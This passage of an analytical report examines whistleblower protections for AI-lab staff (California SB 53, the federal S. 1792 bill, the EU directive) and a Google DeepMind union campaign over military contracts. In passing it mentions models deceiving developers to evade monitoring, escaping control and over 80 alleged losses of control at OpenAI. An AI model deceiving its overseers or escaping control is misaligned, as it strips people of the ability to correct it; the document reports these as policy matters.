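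Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues had become afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He and the other two have an interest in saying so. OpenAI says that spirited and critical debates about safety happen there every day. Both could be right, since arguing with a manager is much safer than messaging an outside researcher. An anonymous staff survey, or a count of how often staff contacted outside evaluators before and after the dismissals, would be better evidence than either side's word.

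OpenAI also wants some caution, since any company that punishes leaks hopes other employees will notice. The harm comes when caution spreads to conversations the company says it welcomes. OpenAI could reduce that harm, without conceding anything about the three researchers, by publishing rules on which outside organizations staff may talk to, which apps they may use, what they must leave out and who can give permission in doubtful cases. Korbak has asked for such rules.

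Without them, employees who are worried enough may go to a reporter instead of METR, which OpenAI would like even less. Talking to METR on an approved system leaves a record that a hostile manager could use against the employee, while an anonymous conversation with a reporter may leave none. The reporter will usually understand the test results less well than METR would and has no duty to protect the company's secrets.

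## Whistleblower laws for AI staff in California, Congress and the European Union

An OpenAI researcher who wants to report a dangerous test result now has more legal protection than Daniel Kokotajlo had in 2024, but only if she reports it through a channel the law covers. Since January 2026, California has protected some AI staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state, even if their employer has broken no law. Since August 2026, EU law has protected people who report breaches of the EU's AI Act. A bill in the US Congress would cover more people and more dangers than California's law does, but it had not become law by early December 2026. All three favor reports to managers or public authorities, and none gives an employee a general right to report her concerns to METR.

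### Who counts as a covered employee

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025. It requires AI developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents, and it adds whistleblower protections to the state's Labor Code. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

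*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research organization LawAI, found only two publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, OpenAI and xAI, and counted only OpenAI as large. There were probably more, because companies rarely publish how much computing power they use.

The strongest protection goes to a "covered employee", someone responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The whistleblower part of the law recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

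- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this leads to death, injury or loss of property.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

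A researcher who tests whether models can help make biological weapons is almost certainly covered, but an engineer who comes across the same result while working to make the model faster may not be. LawAI points out that a court could read the definition of a covered employee broadly enough to include everyone who works on information security, since they protect the model's weights, or narrowly enough to include only part of the safety team. Until a court decides, many employees will have to guess whether they are covered before they report anything.

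Contractors are probably outside the law, unless they can persuade a court that they are really employees. This is a serious omission because developers often hire contractors to attack their models in search of weaknesses. The definition also doesn't mention former employees.

### How bad the danger must be

A covered employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that her information reveals either that the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. A reasonable belief is enough, even if it turns out to be wrong.

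For a risk to be catastrophic, it must be foreseeable and material, and it must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model also has to cause the harm in one of three ways:

- It gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
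- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in similar form, lawful federal government activity, and harm that the model did not materially contribute to. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

The danger George Geary saw in his employer's steel casing might have killed a drilling crew, but a risk of that size would fall well short of the 50-victim threshold. LawAI notes that a model could threaten hundreds of lives without meeting the definition if the deaths would occur in separate incidents. The definition also excludes a cyberattack that a person directs the model to carry out, however large.

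The threshold is also hard to apply in advance. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 1% chance that a model will help someone kill thousands of people. The law does not specify how likely a risk must be to count as material. A judge might well decide that 1% is enough given the number of lives at risk, but the researcher would risk her job by relying on that.

### What California law already protected

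California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, already protected any employee who reasonably believed that an employer had broken a law and reported it to a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. SB 53's most obvious addition is protection for some reports of danger when no one has broken a law.

SB 53's less obvious addition, which may prove more useful, is to turn many of a developer's safety promises into legal duties. A large developer must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. If it skips a test that its framework requires, it breaks the law, and section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports the violation to the government, even one who isn't on the safety team and hasn't estimated how many people might die.

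According to LawAI, the law protects employees for the first time when they correct a developer's public claims about its safety framework. An insider who knows that a published safety report is misleading now has a violation to report. However, the law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. It also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because a promise to "consider" outside testing is much harder to break than a promise to complete it before every launch.

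The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) also restricts contracts. It describes the older law as forbidding any "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents employees from reporting violations. For covered employees, it adds contracts to that list and forbids developers to enforce such contracts. A developer therefore cannot use a confidentiality agreement to stop a covered employee from making a protected report to the attorney general, though it can still use one to stop her from telling a journalist.

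California's law requires a frontier developer to tell covered employees about their rights, by posting notices in the workplace or by writing to them at least once a year. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) credits the law for this requirement and for recognizing that staff need a secure way to report concerns.

### The anonymous channel

Covered employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. They can also use the attorney general's whistleblower hotline and do not have to tell the company first.

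Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. An employee who uses it should receive monthly updates on the investigation and what the company has done. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses.

The quarterly reports make it harder for a middle manager to keep a warning from the directors. But a model can go from final testing to release in much less than three months, so if an employee raises a problem just after one report, the directors may not hear about it until the model is on the market.

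The law requires the process to be "reasonable" but does not define the term. LawAI worries that in-house lawyers, who owe their duty to the company, might run it. OpenAI's 2024 policy has this problem. Companies may also be able to identify who sent an anonymous report, particularly if few people can use the channel, and the law does not explicitly forbid them to try.

Employees can use the channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but to win a retaliation case they must also have had reasonable cause to believe it. An employee who is sincere but has weak evidence could therefore use the channel as intended, lose her anonymity and her job, and have no protection under this part of the law.

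### What happens in court

An employee who sues must show that her report probably contributed to the company's decision to punish her. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. This is a considerably higher standard than showing that its explanation is more likely than not.

She can also ask for a court order while the case continues. The judge must consider whether the company's treatment of her might deter colleagues from reporting, and can grant the order with only reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. An appeal does not suspend the order, so reinstatement could protect her visa and unvested shares until trial. The company can still discipline or dismiss her for unrelated conduct.

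If a whistleblower wins her lawsuit, the court can make the company pay her legal fees as well as damages. The government penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, according to LawAI. That is 0.002% of the revenue threshold for a large developer, so deterrence will have to come mostly from the cost and publicity of a lawsuit.

These rules would matter in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's dismissals. If California law governed the contracts of Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, their work on monitoring plausibly made them covered employees. The board member and senior executive whom Balesni says he consulted would probably count as people with authority, but his messages to Ryan Greenblatt, an outsider, would not be protected.

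The hardest question would be whether either man had warned of a specific and substantial danger. A general worry that future models might become impossible to monitor could be too vague, while a warning about a particular model after the Hugging Face attack would be stronger. If the researchers showed that they had given such a warning and that it contributed to their dismissals, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway for mishandling information, which would put much of the missing evidence before a judge.

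### An illusion of protection?

In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who could use the law and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Calling these protections an illusion goes too far, because the ban on restrictive contracts and the burden-of-proof rule give covered employees real advantages, and other employees can report violations of the new transparency rules. But the criticism is right about an engineer who finds a catastrophic danger outside her job and cannot point to a violation. She may have much less protection than a covered colleague who knows just as much about the danger.

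One argument for the narrow definition is that people who manage serious risks are best placed to judge them, so their reports are likely to be better informed. That would justify giving their reports priority, but it is a poor reason to let a company fire other employees for reporting, especially since the attorney general can decide which reports deserve attention.

LawAI's criticism of what happens after a report is more worrying. The attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if a developer has not broken the law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. California can pass the report to its legislature, its governor or the federal government, but someone would still need the power to act on it. The attorney general's lawsuit against OpenAI in November 2026 suggests the office will look for legal grounds when it considers a danger serious enough,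 but suing is slower and less certain than having an inspector order miners out of a dangerous tunnel.

It is hard to tell how much staff have used the law. No lawsuit under its new retaliation provisions appears to have become public by December 2026. Reports from covered employees are exempt from the state's public records law, and the attorney general does not have to publish anonymized information about them until 2027. Even then, a low number of reports could mean that companies behave well, or that staff do not know their rights or do not trust the law to protect them.

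Other states rely more on their general whistleblower laws. New York's is broader than California's in two ways: it covers contractors, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The state's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will also impose new duties on developers, and staff will be able to report violations of them. Illinois has its own frontier AI law, SB 315, and since 2025 its general whistleblower act has covered some reports of dangers that break no law.

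### Incidents that companies must report themselves

A frontier developer in California must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Failing to report can cost a large developer up to $1 million per violation.

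Employees can help enforce this rule. If an engineer reasonably believes that her company has missed the deadline, the general law protects her if she reports it. LawAI suggests that this gives companies a reason to tell staff when they have filed a report, so that nobody goes to the attorney general by mistake.

But the rule leaves out most near misses. Under it, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face caused no known deaths or injuries, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. The attack would probably qualify only if the model had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Many of the more than 80 losses of control that California alleges in its lawsuit might not have been reportable, though other developers could have learned from each. Aviation has a confidential reporting system largely to collect near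 misses.

Members of Congress have proposed federal versions. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would create a voluntary reporting system, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Such a system could collect reports of near misses that fall below a legal threshold, but it would depend on companies being willing to admit them.

### The federal bill

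The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), or S. 1792, would remove several of California's limits. US Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with five other senators from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and contractors in any job, at any employer engaged in commerce. For example, a hospital employee could use it to report a dangerous diagnostic system.

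The bill covers reports about violations of federal law connected with AI, security lapses that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology, and an employer's "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. LawAI considers the last provision the most important because the employee would not have to identify a broken law.

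There is no minimum number of deaths and no list of ways the model must cause them. An employee could report a chatbot that was encouraging a few vulnerable users to harm themselves, provided the danger was specific and the company had failed to respond to it appropriately. But people can reasonably disagree about what an appropriate response is. If a company delays a launch by two weeks and a researcher wanted two months, a judge may have to decide whether the researcher could reasonably believe two weeks was inadequate.

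This would allow some people who had merely lost an argument to report their employer. That drawback seems acceptable because the bill protects disclosures to regulators, law enforcement, members and committees of Congress, and people inside the company with authority to act, but not to the press or outside safety organizations. Officials can dismiss a weak complaint without publishing a company's secrets.

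An employee who faced retaliation would follow these steps:

1. She files a complaint with the Labor Department, under the procedure that Congress created for airline whistleblowers.
2. The department investigates. As in California, she has to show that her report contributed to the punishment, and the employer needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.
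3. If the department has not made a final decision within 180 days, and she has not caused the delay in bad faith, she can sue in federal court and ask for a jury.

Under the bill, an employee must complain to the Labor Department before suing, and the airline procedure allows only 90 days for that. A researcher who spent her first four months out of work looking for a lawyer could lose her claim. Legal 500 describes the bill as allowing six years to file a claim, but that limit applies to the lawsuit, which must also begin within three years of when the employee learned, or should have learned, the key facts.

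A whistleblower who won her case would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal costs. A researcher with a $400,000 salary who was out of work for a year would receive $800,000 in back pay. The bill doesn't mention equity, so she might have to argue separately that her lost shares were part of the harm.

No contract, including an exit agreement, could waive these rights or require staff to go through arbitration before seeking relief. Arbitration is usually private, so a company could otherwise use it to keep the accusation and the outcome from the public.

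AIWI, an organization that supports AI whistleblowers, wants Congress to strengthen the bill and pass it. In comparing the bill with best practice, AIWI notes that it covers former employees and contractors and "stops there". Staff at an outside evaluator, for instance, would gain little because they don't work for the developer, which might punish them by withdrawing access. Sayidali and colleagues also want Congress to expand the existing proposals, and argue that a good whistleblower law has to fit its industry.

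The bill may also leave a gap in trade-secret law. A company might argue that the existing federal immunity, which is limited to suspected violations of law, does not cover a report about a danger that breaks no law. Congress could prevent that dispute by extending the immunity to every disclosure the bill protects.

### Why it has not passed

*Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, lists 22 groups that endorsed the bill in a letter to the chairman of the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, which has jurisdiction over it. The groups emphasized that insiders had often exposed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal". By May 2026 the bill had seven sponsors, three Republicans and four Democrats, but the last action BillTrack50 had recorded was the bill's referral to the committee a year earlier.

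In June 2026, supporters tried to get around the committee by proposing the protections as an amendment to the defense authorization bill, which Congress passes almost every year. The House passed its version of the bill on July 22 by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*, but the Senate had failed to open debate on its version on July 14.

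In late September, Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can stop by objecting. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) reported that senators from both parties were blocking each other's bills that week. The whistleblower bill was still pending in November, so the attempt evidently failed, but that is weak evidence of how the bill would do in an ordinary vote.

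In early December, negotiators were still working on the defense bill. If its final text does not include the whistleblower protections and Congress does not pass them separately, S. 1792 will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. A member of Congress would then have to reintroduce it, and it would start over in committee.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in the November elections. New committee chairs could give the bill its first hearing. It has sponsors in both parties, so it may be easier to pass than more ambitious AI laws, but it had them in 2025 too and did not get a hearing.

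### Could Congress cancel California's law?

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the draft would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to federal regulators, with fines of up to $1 million a day. It would also preempt, or override, state laws on AI model development for three years. Labor groups and AI safety advocates objected to the preemption.

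The preemption would leave generally applicable privacy, consumer protection and civil rights laws in place, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

It is less clear how this would affect California's whistleblowers. Section 1102.5 would probably survive because it applies to every industry. It also protects reports of federal violations, so an employee could still report a developer that broke the new federal rules. The part of SB 53 written only for AI developers would be much more vulnerable. If it did not survive, covered employees could lose their protection for reporting catastrophic dangers when no law has been broken, which Section 1102.5 doesn't offer. S. 1792 would more than replace that protection, but only if Congress passed it too.

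Obernolte and Trahan later split their draft into 11 bills, and introduced the rules for the most powerful models separately as the FRONTIER Act. By November, Trahan was revising that act to preempt only weaker state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe two competing proposals, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, and note that none of the three bills would override stronger state laws. California's protections therefore look considerably less likely to be overridden than they did in June.

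The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. An employee with a concern could then speak to an official who already understood the model, which might help more than another hotline. But the bill was still a draft in December, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

The White House has tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to identify and challenge state laws they considered too onerous, and to consider withholding some grants from states that had them (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, argued that an executive order cannot block states from regulating AI. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, but an order telling agencies to look for conflicts does not cancel a state law by itself.

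### Would rewards help?

Neither SB 53 nor S. 1792 pays people for reporting. The federal bill's double back pay compensates only people who have suffered retaliation. As Legal 500 notes, AI staff may still earn a reward under the False Claims Act if they expose fraud.

The simplest way for lawmakers to follow Beri and Baker's advice to pay AI whistleblowers would be to copy the SEC and give them 10% to 30% of the penalties. Under SB 53, a whistleblower would then receive $100,000 to $300,000 for a single violation that drew the maximum penalty of $1 million. Even the larger amount is far less than the nearly $2 million in vested equity that Kokotajlo risked, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

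The daily fines in the Great American AI Act draft would support much larger rewards. A company that left a violation uncorrected for 30 days could owe $30 million, and the same percentages would give the whistleblower $3 million to $9 million. But because the reward would grow with each day of fines, an employee who noticed the violation on the first day would have a reason to wait. An AI whistleblower program would need to penalize delay more strictly than the SEC does, since people could die in the meantime.

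### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, protects people who report breaches of many kinds of EU law. Each member state applies it through its own legislation. Since August 2, 2026, it has also covered breaches of the AI Act.

An employee still needs to report a breach, but this is much easier than in the United States because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents. If a company sells a model in Europe while ignoring evidence that the model helps people make biological weapons, a researcher can report a breach of those duties. The directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without technically breaking it.

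The directive protects far more people than either American law would. Besides current and former employees, it covers job applicants, contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders, board members and trainees. It also protects colleagues and relatives who could suffer retaliation at work because of the report. LawAI thinks California's failure to protect relatives could discourage staff in the San Francisco Bay Area from reporting, since both members of a couple there often work in AI.

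Under the EU's Whistleblower Directive, companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge each report within seven days and normally respond within three months. People can also go directly to a public authority instead. The directive protects people who go to the press only in certain cases, such as when there is an imminent danger to the public or an authority has failed to act in time. If someone suffers harm at work after reporting, the employer must prove that it had a justified reason other than the report.

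The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously, in any official EU language, and exchange messages with the office through an encrypted inbox. The EU's whistleblower directive did not specifically protect people who sent reports about the AI Act until nine months after the tool opened.

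The office has much more power to act on a report than California's attorney general does. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. It may not have enough experts, though, to judge a difficult report quickly.

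Many people who build frontier models fall partly or wholly outside the EU system. A researcher in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office, but if her employer fires her, a European court may have no practical way to reinstate her. The AI Act generally does not cover research on a model before it reaches the market, and may not cover a model that a company uses only internally. It also excludes systems used only for military or national security purposes. Staff at Google DeepMind's London headquarters cannot rely on the directive because the UK has left the EU, but a 1998 British law protects workers who report dangers to health or safety.

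The table compares the main regimes as they stood in December 2026.

| Regime | Who it covers | What they can report | To whom | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law | Employees | Suspected violations of law | Government agencies, managers, colleagues with authority to investigate | Damages, court orders, legal fees |
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic dangers and violations of SB 53's transparency rules | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, covered colleagues with authority to act | Damages, court orders, legal fees |
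| New York's general law | Employees, former employees and contractors | Suspected violations of law and substantial, specific dangers to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies | Reinstatement, back pay, court orders |
| S. 1792 (not yet law) | Employees, contractors and former staff | Violations of federal law, security lapses and failures to respond to substantial, specific dangers | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, colleagues with authority to act | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, legal fees |
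| EU directive | Employees, former staff, applicants, contractors, shareholders, relatives and others | Breaches of the AI Act and other EU laws | The company, national authorities, the AI Office and, under certain conditions, the public | Compensation and other remedies under national law |

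## Google DeepMind: a union campaign over military use

Whistleblower laws help people who report a danger or a broken rule, but do little for staff who object to a contract that their employer signed lawfully and defends in public. Many employees at the London headquarters of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, object in this way to military use of their work. In May 2026 two unions asked Google for recognition, which would make them the bargaining representatives of a group of workers. An employer can recognise a union voluntarily or be legally ordered to do so. Google refused, and by early December the unions were waiting for a public body to decide whether their case could go ahead.

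### From Project Maven to the Pentagon deal

In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a US Defense Department program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a petition against it and several resigned, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026). Google withdrew the following year. It also pledged not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

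The protest changed what Google did, but Maven continued with other companies. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* says the military has reportedly used Maven for targeting in the Iran war.

Google removed the pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, co-wrote a post at the time arguing that democracies should lead AI development and that companies should help governments protect national security. The pledge was only company policy, so Google could drop it without anyone else's approval.

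By then some staff were already unhappy about Project Nimbus, a contract of about $1.2 billion under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government. In late April 2026 Google also agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals as Fears Grow* reports that the agreement allows "any lawful government purpose" but restricts both domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human oversight. More than 600 Google employees signed a letter opposing the deal.

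### Who has voted

DeepMind employees in the Communication Workers Union (CWU) voted 98% in favor of seeking union recognition. Gizmodo's *DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Following Google’s Pentagon AI Deal* reports that employees told The Guardian the vote took place in April, but the CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) dates it to May. On May 5, the CWU and Unite, a larger union, asked Google to recognize them jointly.

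According to several headlines, DeepMind's workers had voted to unionize, but most of them had not voted. Union members can be expected to want their employer to recognize their union. The CWU did not give the number of voters in its statement. Google told Nolan that there had been "no vote to unionize", which is accurate if Google meant a vote of all the staff concerned.

A general vote can go very differently. In November 2026, UK staff at the video game company Rockstar rejected union recognition by 75.3% to 24.7%, on a turnout of 93.2%, according to Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026). Rockstar had fired 31 union members a year earlier, and the ballot coincided with the launch of its biggest game, so the result is a poor guide to how DeepMind staff would vote. But it shows that committed union members can badly misjudge how their colleagues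 will vote.

Google rejected the request on May 19 but offered to talk through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. The meetings produced no agreement. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, complained that management had treated the meetings as an "administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith from the start. On November 12 the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that decides recognition disputes, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which summarizes a WIRED report.

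### How a union wins recognition in Britain

The committee can order an unwilling employer to recognize a union. The Employment Rights Act 2025 removed two of the hurdles, and the process now works like this:

1. The union asks for recognition for a defined group of workers, called the bargaining unit. The employer has 10 working days to reply. If it refuses but offers to negotiate, the two sides get another 20 working days, which they can agree to extend, as Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) explains.
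2. If the talks fail, the union applies to the committee. Normally at least 10% of the bargaining unit must be members, though the act lets ministers lower that figure to as little as 2%. The union no longer has to show at this stage that most of the unit would probably support recognition.
3. The two sides try to agree on the bargaining unit, and the committee decides if they can't. If the unit changes, the committee checks that the application is still valid.
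4. If most of the unit already belongs to the union, the committee can order recognition without a ballot. Otherwise, it arranges a secret ballot.
5. The union wins if more people vote for recognition than against it. Before the act, the yes votes also had to make up at least 40% of the whole unit.
6. After a win, the two sides negotiate over how they will bargain. If they cannot agree, the committee imposes a method that covers pay, hours and holiday.

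The end of the 40% rule could decide the outcome at DeepMind. In a unit of 1,000 people, the old rule required at least 400 yes votes. Now the unions need only a majority of those who vote, so 251 yes votes are enough if 500 people vote. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that organizers still hope more than half the staff will take part. A union that loses a statutory ballot normally has to wait three years before applying again for the same group.

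The Central Arbitration Committee does not appear to have accepted the application or ordered a ballot by early December 2026. Steinhorn wrote on December 1 that staff would vote "soon", but that seems to be what the organizers expect. The delay is normal. The committee's *Acceptance Decision* (2026) came 29 days after the application in a case about security and reception staff, and the same wait at DeepMind would end around December 11. Cases take longer when the bargaining unit is in question. The committee's *Validity Decision* (2026) came after 83 days in a case about maintenance workers, who first needed an agreed unit. The committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) concerns Google UK and the same two unions, but relates to an earlier application.

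The size of DeepMind's bargaining unit is also unclear. Nolan reports around 1,000 staff tied to the London office, and Steinhorn reports 1,200. Bot Mutiny gives roughly 1,000 in "product-focused roles". If the unions defined the unit by role, it may leave out part of the office, which would explain the difference. Google could challenge the unit's definition, and changing it would change who votes and how many members the unions need.

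Unions also have a new way to reach people who have not joined. Since October 30, 2026, employers have had eight weeks to agree terms when a union asks for access to the workplace. If the two sides fail to agree, the committee can set the terms, and an employer that keeps refusing can be fined up to £500,000, according to *顺应新劳工法 谷歌英国允许工会进入办公室招募会员* in Singapore's Lianhe Zaobao.

Google quickly reached an access agreement with another union, Prospect (Kelly, 2026, *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*). It covers about 7,000 employees but not DeepMind, which is expected to have a separate arrangement, according to UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees*. The agreement gives Prospect a chance to recruit but does not require Google to bargain with it.

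### What Google would have to negotiate

The campaign's four main demands are that Google stop the Israeli and US militaries from using its AI, restore the pledge on weapons and surveillance, create an independent body to oversee ethics, and let individuals refuse to work on projects they consider immoral.

The unions' formal request is much narrower. LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* reports that they asked to bargain over pay, hours and holiday, and that business strategy and corporate governance are understood to fall outside collective bargaining. Even if the committee ordered recognition, therefore, Google would not have to discuss its military contracts. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind's management has made this point to the organizers, and management is basically right about what the law can compel.

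Staff would be voting on union recognition, not on the military work that prompted the campaign. A majority for recognition would therefore not prove that most staff want Google to cancel its military contracts. An engineer who supports the Pentagon deal might vote yes because she wants help negotiating her pay, while a colleague who hates the deal might vote no because he distrusts unions.

### How staff could win more than the law requires

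The law sets a minimum, and an employer can agree to more. Rockstar's proposed agreement would have given staff a right to be consulted about AI and layoffs, along with bargaining over pay and pensions. Google could likewise let union representatives see its reviews of military contracts, or let staff decline certain work.

British law presumes that a collective agreement is not legally binding unless it includes a written statement that it is. But some of its terms can become part of each worker's employment contract, which a court can enforce. A right to refuse certain projects fits well in such a contract because it concerns an individual's duties. Google might find a promise not to sell AI to armies almost as easy to drop as the 2018 pledge, since that promise doesn't fit well in an individual's contract.

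If Google refuses, staff can threaten to stop working, and a union does not need recognition to call a strike. The campaign has talked about "research strikes", in which staff would avoid work likely to improve core products such as Gemini. But an employer can generally sue a union over a strike unless the dispute is mainly about employment matters, such as working conditions or dismissals.

In 1977 a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to South Africa, to protest apartheid. The Court of Appeal held in BBC v Hearn that this was not a trade dispute, but Lord Denning suggested it could have become one if the union had asked for a contract term allowing its members to refuse such work. A later judge warned that unions cannot turn any political quarrel into an employment dispute just by demanding a new term. On this reasoning, a strike for the right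 to refuse military projects has a reasonable chance of legal protection, while a strike to end Nimbus probably has very little.

Staff disagree about how much bargaining power they have. Those who spoke to Steinhorn think it is considerable, because DeepMind's researchers are hard to replace and the company worries about losing them. Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry had weakened their position since Maven. Both may be true. A few dozen leading researchers could seriously damage DeepMind by leaving together, but because they can easily find other jobs, they often have the least need to stay and push for change.

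Several have already left. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety, resigned in June 2026. Andreas Kirsch, another researcher, and Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had helped organize the union, followed in October. Google still had both contracts when the unions applied in November.

### Refusing to do the work

Under an ordinary employment contract, an employee who refuses a lawful assignment risks discipline or dismissal. British equality law protects some philosophical beliefs, but it doesn't give employees a general right to choose their projects. A negotiated right of refusal would therefore give them protection beyond what the law provides.

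Employees' refusal to work on a military project might not stop it. Suppose 40 people at DeepMind have the skills to adapt a model for a military customer, and the job needs five of them. Even if 30 refuse, ten remain, twice as many as the job needs. The project would be short of staff only if at least 36 refused, and Google could still hire someone else or move the work to another country.

General-purpose models complicate a right to refuse military projects. Liguori felt implicated even though she had spent three years using machine learning to help electricity grids run more efficiently, not working on weapons. The Pentagon gets Gemini, which hundreds of people who never took part in a military project have helped improve. A right to refuse military projects would cover the engineer who installs the model on a classified network but not the one who trained it to reason. If it covered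 both, staff could refuse to work on Google's main AI product, and Google seems unlikely to agree to that. A research strike would at least account for this problem, because it would target the shared model.

### The arguments over military work

Organizers argue that Google has abandoned the principles it used to recruit them and that petitions no longer work. Some think almost any service to the Israeli military is wrong. One employee told Computer Weekly that even administrative uses make what the employee called genocide "cheaper, faster and more efficient". A UN commission of inquiry has accused Israel of genocide, and Israel strongly rejects the charge. Others worry mainly about control. Kirsch told the BBC that current models are not robust enough for military use, and that Google seems to have no right to veto how the Pentagon uses them.

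Google says it reviews public-sector contracts through a consistent process that includes checks against its acceptable-use policies and AI principles. It also has dedicated channels for staff to raise concerns and forbids retaliation, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*. In April a spokeswoman said Google was proud to support national security alongside other technology companies, and agreed that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. On the union, Google says it values direct dialogue with staff and has listened to "both those seeking to unionize and those opposed".

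The opponents have said little in public, so the best account of their views comes from Liguori, who disagrees with them. She told The Intercept that many colleagues believe the West must defend itself against Russia and China, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. She sees broad agreement inside DeepMind against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but much more debate about military use in general. If she is right, the campaign would probably gain support by focusing on those two limits and whether Google can enforce them, instead of asking the company to give up all military customers.

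The organizers should answer their argument that if Google withdraws and a less careful company takes the contract, as happened with Maven, the military may end up with worse safeguards. But the argument holds only if Google uses its position to insist on good safeguards, and staff cannot judge whether it does without seeing the contracts and how Google enforces them.

### Would a union reveal anything new?

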